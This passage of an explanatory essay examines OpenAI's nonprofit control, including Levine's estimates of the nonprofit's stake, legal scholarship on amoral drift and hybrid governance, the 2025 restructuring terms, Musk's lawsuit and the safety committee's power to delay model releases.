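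The higher figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the time. If the nonprofit kept $130 billion and lost $500 billion, it must have started with $630 billion, more than the whole company was worth. Mowshowitz first believed that the valuation left out the nonprofit's share, then corrected the post and apologized. The figure works only if OpenAI was worth much more than investors had just valued it at. Mowshowitz may well have believed this, since he was also considering the possibility of a public offering at $1 trillion.

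Some LessWrong readers objected to the accusation of theft. One argued that the valuation already assumed OpenAI would probably become an ordinary for-profit company. If so, the valuation cannot show what the nonprofit's share was worth under the old terms, because a company that kept those terms would have sold for less. Another thought the nonprofit might have exchanged a large share of a small company for a small share of a large one. In this reader's view, nobody could tell which was worth more until OpenAI disclosed the terms of the extra stock it had promised the nonprofit if its share price rose more than tenfold.

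Levine's number was useful because it gave the argument a threshold in dollars, but Mowshowitz could have made the argument without it. He had written about the nonprofit's compensation a year earlier, and he also quoted Greg Brockman's less specific statement that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, used the same promise to argue that the nonprofit had given up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

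Mowshowitz also used the estimate to address how much the nonprofit should get. Levine's column was about how much stock Microsoft should get, and mentioned the nonprofit's future stake only in passing. But his joke about the bankers has an awkward implication for OpenAI's investors, because if Goldman Sachs persuaded Microsoft that profits would be astronomical, it would also have shown that nearly all of them belonged to the nonprofit.

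Wiblin explained that even a small chance of such profits matters, because a 1% chance of $100 trillion is worth about $1 trillion on average, even if the nonprofit gets nothing in the other 99% of outcomes. Levine's rough method treats OpenAI's $157 billion valuation as its total profit, which leaves the nonprofit with less than 2%. That was good enough for a column about Microsoft, but it omits the unlikely futures that gave the nonprofit's claim most of its value. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Chan Loui added that new investors wanted the caps removed, which they would have little reason to request if they never expected to reach them.

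### Chan Loui and the donation line

Chan Loui called the donation line one of her favorite quotes. Levine had used it shortly before, in *Who Owns OpenAI?*, but she almost certainly did not get it from him. She attributes it to the operating agreement and introduces it with a clause that Levine's column does not quote, which says that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. Earlier in 2024 she had also published a paper with two colleagues about the board's control of OpenAI's subsidiaries. An article in ProMarket likewise takes the phrase from OpenAI's agreements with investors.

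Chan Loui also mentioned that OpenAI had stopped calling Microsoft a "minority owner", and like Levine she connected the change with antitrust. She could have taken this from him, but she dated the change to December 2023, which he did not, and her guess that OpenAI was responding to inquiries from antitrust authorities was more specific than his explanation.

She also worried about the nonprofit's representation, which Levine's account of the bankers leaves out. She pointed out that OpenAI's bank represented the company as a whole and not necessarily the nonprofit, which had separate lawyers but, as far as she knew, no valuation experts of its own. She and Wiblin also doubted that any sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because its purpose was to guide how OpenAI developed AGI, and making grants from outside might not give it the same influence.

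80,000 Hours posted extracts from the interview on the EA Forum, including the donation line. Some members probably first came across the line through a nonprofit lawyer rather than Money Stuff.

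## Legal scholarship and the later record of nonprofit control

### Levine in the footnotes

In 2025 the Harvard Law Review published *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter on why AI companies with public-spirited missions end up pursuing profit. Levine appears in one of its 184 footnotes, number 155, which cites his October 2024 column *Who Owns OpenAI?* for the statement that many people see Microsoft as "the de facto owner of OpenAI".

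The chapter cites Levine's column to support a statement of fact, which the column doesn't do very well. The column was about how uncertain Microsoft's share was, and one columnist is thin evidence of what many people think. The chapter borrows no phrase or argument from him. It also uses a profit cap of 100 times the investment instead of the tenfold cap behind his $272 billion estimate.

The donation line appears twice in the chapter, both times with a footnote to OpenAI's website, so this use is independent of Levine's columns. The second time, the chapter applies the line to OpenAI's fundraising before it had a for-profit company. That is too early, because OpenAI wrote the warning for investors in that company.

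*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), by the law professors Fan and Nguyen, includes a much longer case study of OpenAI, with about a hundred footnotes to news reports, court filings and OpenAI's announcements. None of them cites Levine. The professors put Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, as he did in his column, but they took the figure from the news site GeekWire and from OpenAI.

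*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law, says that insofar as the affair was a dispute about existential risk, it was "a victory of the capitalists over the catastrophists". The phrase sounds like Levine's writing, but the passage's footnotes cite OpenAI's early announcements and an article in Wired.

Anyone searching law journals for Levine will also find Ronit Levine-Schnur, a senior lecturer at Tel Aviv University who writes about OpenAI with Moran Ofir of the University of Haifa. Their 2026 post for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance*, does not cite Matt Levine. Footnote 155 is the only known citation of his OpenAI columns in legal scholarship, though there may be others, since search engines cover footnotes poorly.

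### Employees and suppliers with equity

The main argument of the Harvard chapter comes from a 2017 paper by the professors Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Another scholar, Roberto Tallarita, had applied that paper to AI companies in December 2023. In the paper's example, a public company has social commitments, and a bidder offers to buy it and raise profits by dropping them. A small shareholder may dislike the plan, but her vote won't decide the matter, so she feels little responsibility and takes the money. The directors expect this, so they drop the commitments themselves to keep bidders away. Hart and Zingales called this amoral drift. Their remedies move power from ordinary shareholders to the board or to a controlling owner.

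OpenAI had applied that remedy about as thoroughly as anyone could, since its investors had no say in choosing the directors, but the board still lost. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders when the real threat came from its employees and Microsoft. It had given them a large stake in its future profits, and it couldn't operate without either of them. The paper calls such people and companies "superstakeholders". Unlike shareholders, who can complain or sell when they dislike a decision, superstakeholders can stop the company's work.

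Equity also changes what these people want. An employee who earns only a salary usually prefers a cautious employer, because he may lose his job if a gamble fails and earns nothing extra if it succeeds. A supplier waiting for payment has the same preference. Once they hold equity, they share in the gains and start to favor risk, as investors do. OpenAI's employees had even less reason for caution, since competitors were eager to hire them. But a startup can hardly avoid paying people in equity, because it has little cash and the people it needs most can demand a lot.

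After Altman's firing, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. By February 2024, with Altman back, employees could sell at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI was already public knowledge before the firing. In June 2023, five months before Levine's first column on the firing, Bloomberg reported Altman's view that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

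Levine's column on the staff and the board already contained much of this argument. The Harvard chapter improves on it by grouping Microsoft with the employees. But the chapter says little about Levine's argument that OpenAI had to hire people who were unusually keen to build AGI. Such people would want to build it even if they were paid a flat salary.

As remedies, the chapter suggests paying employees in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals over three years, and issuing bonds that convert into stock if the founders abandon the mission. The cash from the bonds would pay people who would otherwise demand equity. The authors see problems with both ideas. Whoever measures safety would gain great power over everyone's pay, some dangers may not appear until long after three years, and few lenders would accept a low return for the sake of a mission. If Levine is right about hiring,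 a company could also fix everyone's incentives and still employ people who would rebel against a board that told them to stop.

Fan and Nguyen admit they can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI, and they are least convincing about motive. The staff letter accused the board of undermining the mission, while Fan and Nguyen attribute the backlash from staff and investors to fear of instability. But if nearly all the staff threaten to leave, the board is in the same difficulty whether they do so for their shares or out of loyalty to Altman.

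### Legitimacy without constraint

The Harvard authors describe an outmatched board. Ofir and Levine-Schnur argue in their post that OpenAI's structure was incoherent from the start. *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (Levine-Schnur and Ofir, 2025) makes the same case at greater length.

Ofir and Levine-Schnur argue that a company like OpenAI combines the weaknesses of a charity and a business. An ordinary charity can't distribute its surplus to private owners, and ideally its directors are independent of commercial interests. An ordinary company faces pressure from shareholders and the threat of a takeover. OpenAI escaped much of both kinds of discipline. The directors who represented the public had no shareholders or money behind them, while people closer to the investors ran the day-to-day business. In their post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, they conclude that the nonprofit's symbolic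 power "provides legitimacy without substantive constraint".

Fan and Nguyen's main example is Altman's return, which they say shows that nonprofit control was illusory. That claim is too strong. They write that the directors who had supported his removal were dismissed, but one of them, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. They also report that WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing, found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal but that the board had acted within its broad discretion. So the directors had real power to remove him and used it lawfully, though the removal lasted only five days.

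Ofir and Levine-Schnur also argue that either OpenAI's charitable promises were genuine and it broke them, or they were a front all along. They quote Greg Brockman's November 2017 diary, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", which shows that at least one founder had doubts well before OpenAI created its for-profit arm. But people can mean a promise and later find they would have to give up too much to keep it, which is roughly what gwern thought had happened to Altman.

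They advise governments either to make nonprofit constraints binding or to accept that these are for-profit companies and regulate them as such. By the time they wrote, two state attorneys general had already tried the first option.

### What the investors did not get

In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on condition that it restructure. Fan and Nguyen report that the deal called for ending the nonprofit board's control and the limits on investors' returns. If OpenAI didn't do this within two years, the investors could take their money back or adjust the valuation. That December, OpenAI announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of others affected. This corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would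 do charitable work.

Opponents of ending nonprofit control appealed to the two officials who could stop it, attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated. In April 2025, legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees sent them an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). The signatories argued that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, not to build AGI, so the company couldn't justify giving up nonprofit control just by saying that it needed money to build AGI. Twelve former employees made a similar argument to the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and warned that without nonprofit control OpenAI would face pressure to "cut corners" on safety. Public Citizen wanted at least $30 billion for independent charities if the nonprofit lost control, and cited the 1990s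 conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross of California, which had produced more than $3.2 billion for charity.

Attorneys general have this role because hardly anyone else can enforce a charity's purpose. Under Delaware law, a charity's donors and the people it is supposed to help generally cannot sue. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas 2026) is an essay on OpenAI's legal duties that does not cite Levine. It reports that the two offices raised the possibility of blocking the plan and negotiated with OpenAI at length. In October 2025 they let a revised version go ahead. Jennings's office said it did not object, on the understanding that the nonprofit would keep control.

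| | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's role | Charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science | Appoints and removes the company's directors, and oversees safety |
| Safety decisions | Company's directors balance several interests | Company's directors consider only the mission |
| Nonprofit's stake | Shares at a value set by independent advisers | About 26% |
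| Investors' returns | Ordinary stock | Ordinary stock |

Microsoft received about 27% of the company, and employees and other investors hold 47%. The nonprofit chooses all the directors, although others own almost three quarters of the company.

These terms are the best evidence against the idea that investors always get their way. Investors had made a very large payment conditional on ending nonprofit control, but the nonprofit kept control. They received ordinary stock in place of capped returns, which may have mattered more to them. It is hard to say how much the open letter contributed, since the attorneys general had to examine the plan anyway.

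But the nonprofit kept control because state officials could block the deal, not through its own strength. Levine's question about "controls" and "MONEY" leaves those officials out. Given their role, the Mutual Fund Observer reader who stressed the board's legal duties looks more perceptive.

### The same people on both boards

The obvious objection to the new arrangement is that most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes control as running through "overlapping board structures". In February 2026 Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation Governance Paradox* put the overlap at seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, though the page is automatically compiled and so is weak authority for a number. If that is right, most of the people with the power to remove the company's directors are company directors themselves.

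Research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, gives this objection some support. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites findings that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the managers committed to more than profit. But the same research found that such companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves almost as owners. The Harvard authors also suspect that OpenAI's board in 2023 was too remote from the staff and Microsoft to predict how they would react. Directors who sit on both boards are less likely to make that mistake, but they may also be less likely to fire executives.

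It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the new duties. On most matters other than safety, the company's directors have to balance the mission with shareholders' interests, and Latsonas points out that Delaware's courts have not yet said what a proper balance is. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore the public benefit, but they have little reason to sue if the neglect is profitable. Enforcement would again fall mainly to the attorneys general. Jennings has said her office is "not shy" about going to court.

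### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case against OpenAI could have settled whether the company had broken its charitable promises. He had given it about $38 million in its early years, and he argued that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI share its technology openly and remain a nonprofit. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he asked the court to undo the reorganization and dismiss both men, and sought up to $180 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft.

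Ofir and Levine-Schnur had called the trial a critical test of whether hybrid companies could keep their commitments. It lasted about three weeks, and on 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the unanimous verdict was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

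The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, a question Michigan Public (2026) says it "sidestepped". The jury also did not reach the claim against Microsoft. OpenAI won, but it cannot say that a court approved its conduct or its new structure. The verdict also does not support Ofir and Levine-Schnur's prediction that hybrid companies cannot keep their promises, because the case ended before anyone tested that prediction.

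### Delayed releases

The trial did produce some evidence about the nonprofit's strongest remaining power. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leads OpenAI's four-member Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that the committee's concerns ranged well beyond existential risk. The article gives the example of a chatbot that harms its users' mental health.

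The committee predates the 2025 terms. In August 2024 its members included Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, and critics questioned its independence. Both had left by mid-September, when OpenAI announced a new version of the committee. The Decoder reported then that the committee and the full board could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. The agreements of October 2025 added a promise to the states, which OpenAI cannot drop as easily as its own policy.

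*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and gave OpenAI 90% for oversight by its board, the joint highest score. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less. But the scores are for written policies, and OpenAI's board also had strong formal powers in 2023. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board-level safety committee at every AI startup.

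For some time nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the committee used its powers. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality, according to Tech Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter — and Why He Matters at OpenAI*. At the Musk trial he testified that it had delayed some releases. Not for Private Gain (2026), an update from the campaign behind the open letter, calls this "some limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. That assessment seems fair, especially coming from people who had opposed OpenAI's original plan. Kolter's testimony counts against the claim that nonprofit oversight is purely symbolic. But he was describing his own committee's work, in a case accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. The delays may also date from before October 2025, in which case the new terms did not cause them.

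In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a new model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, but said it would still release the model eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model for that reason. Unless Kolter's committee ordered the pause, it is evidence of caution among OpenAI's managers but little evidence of how much control the nonprofit has. That control would face a harder test if the committee refused a release that the managers, the staff and Microsoft all wanted. The directors would then be in much the same position as in November 2023, and no such standoff has become public.
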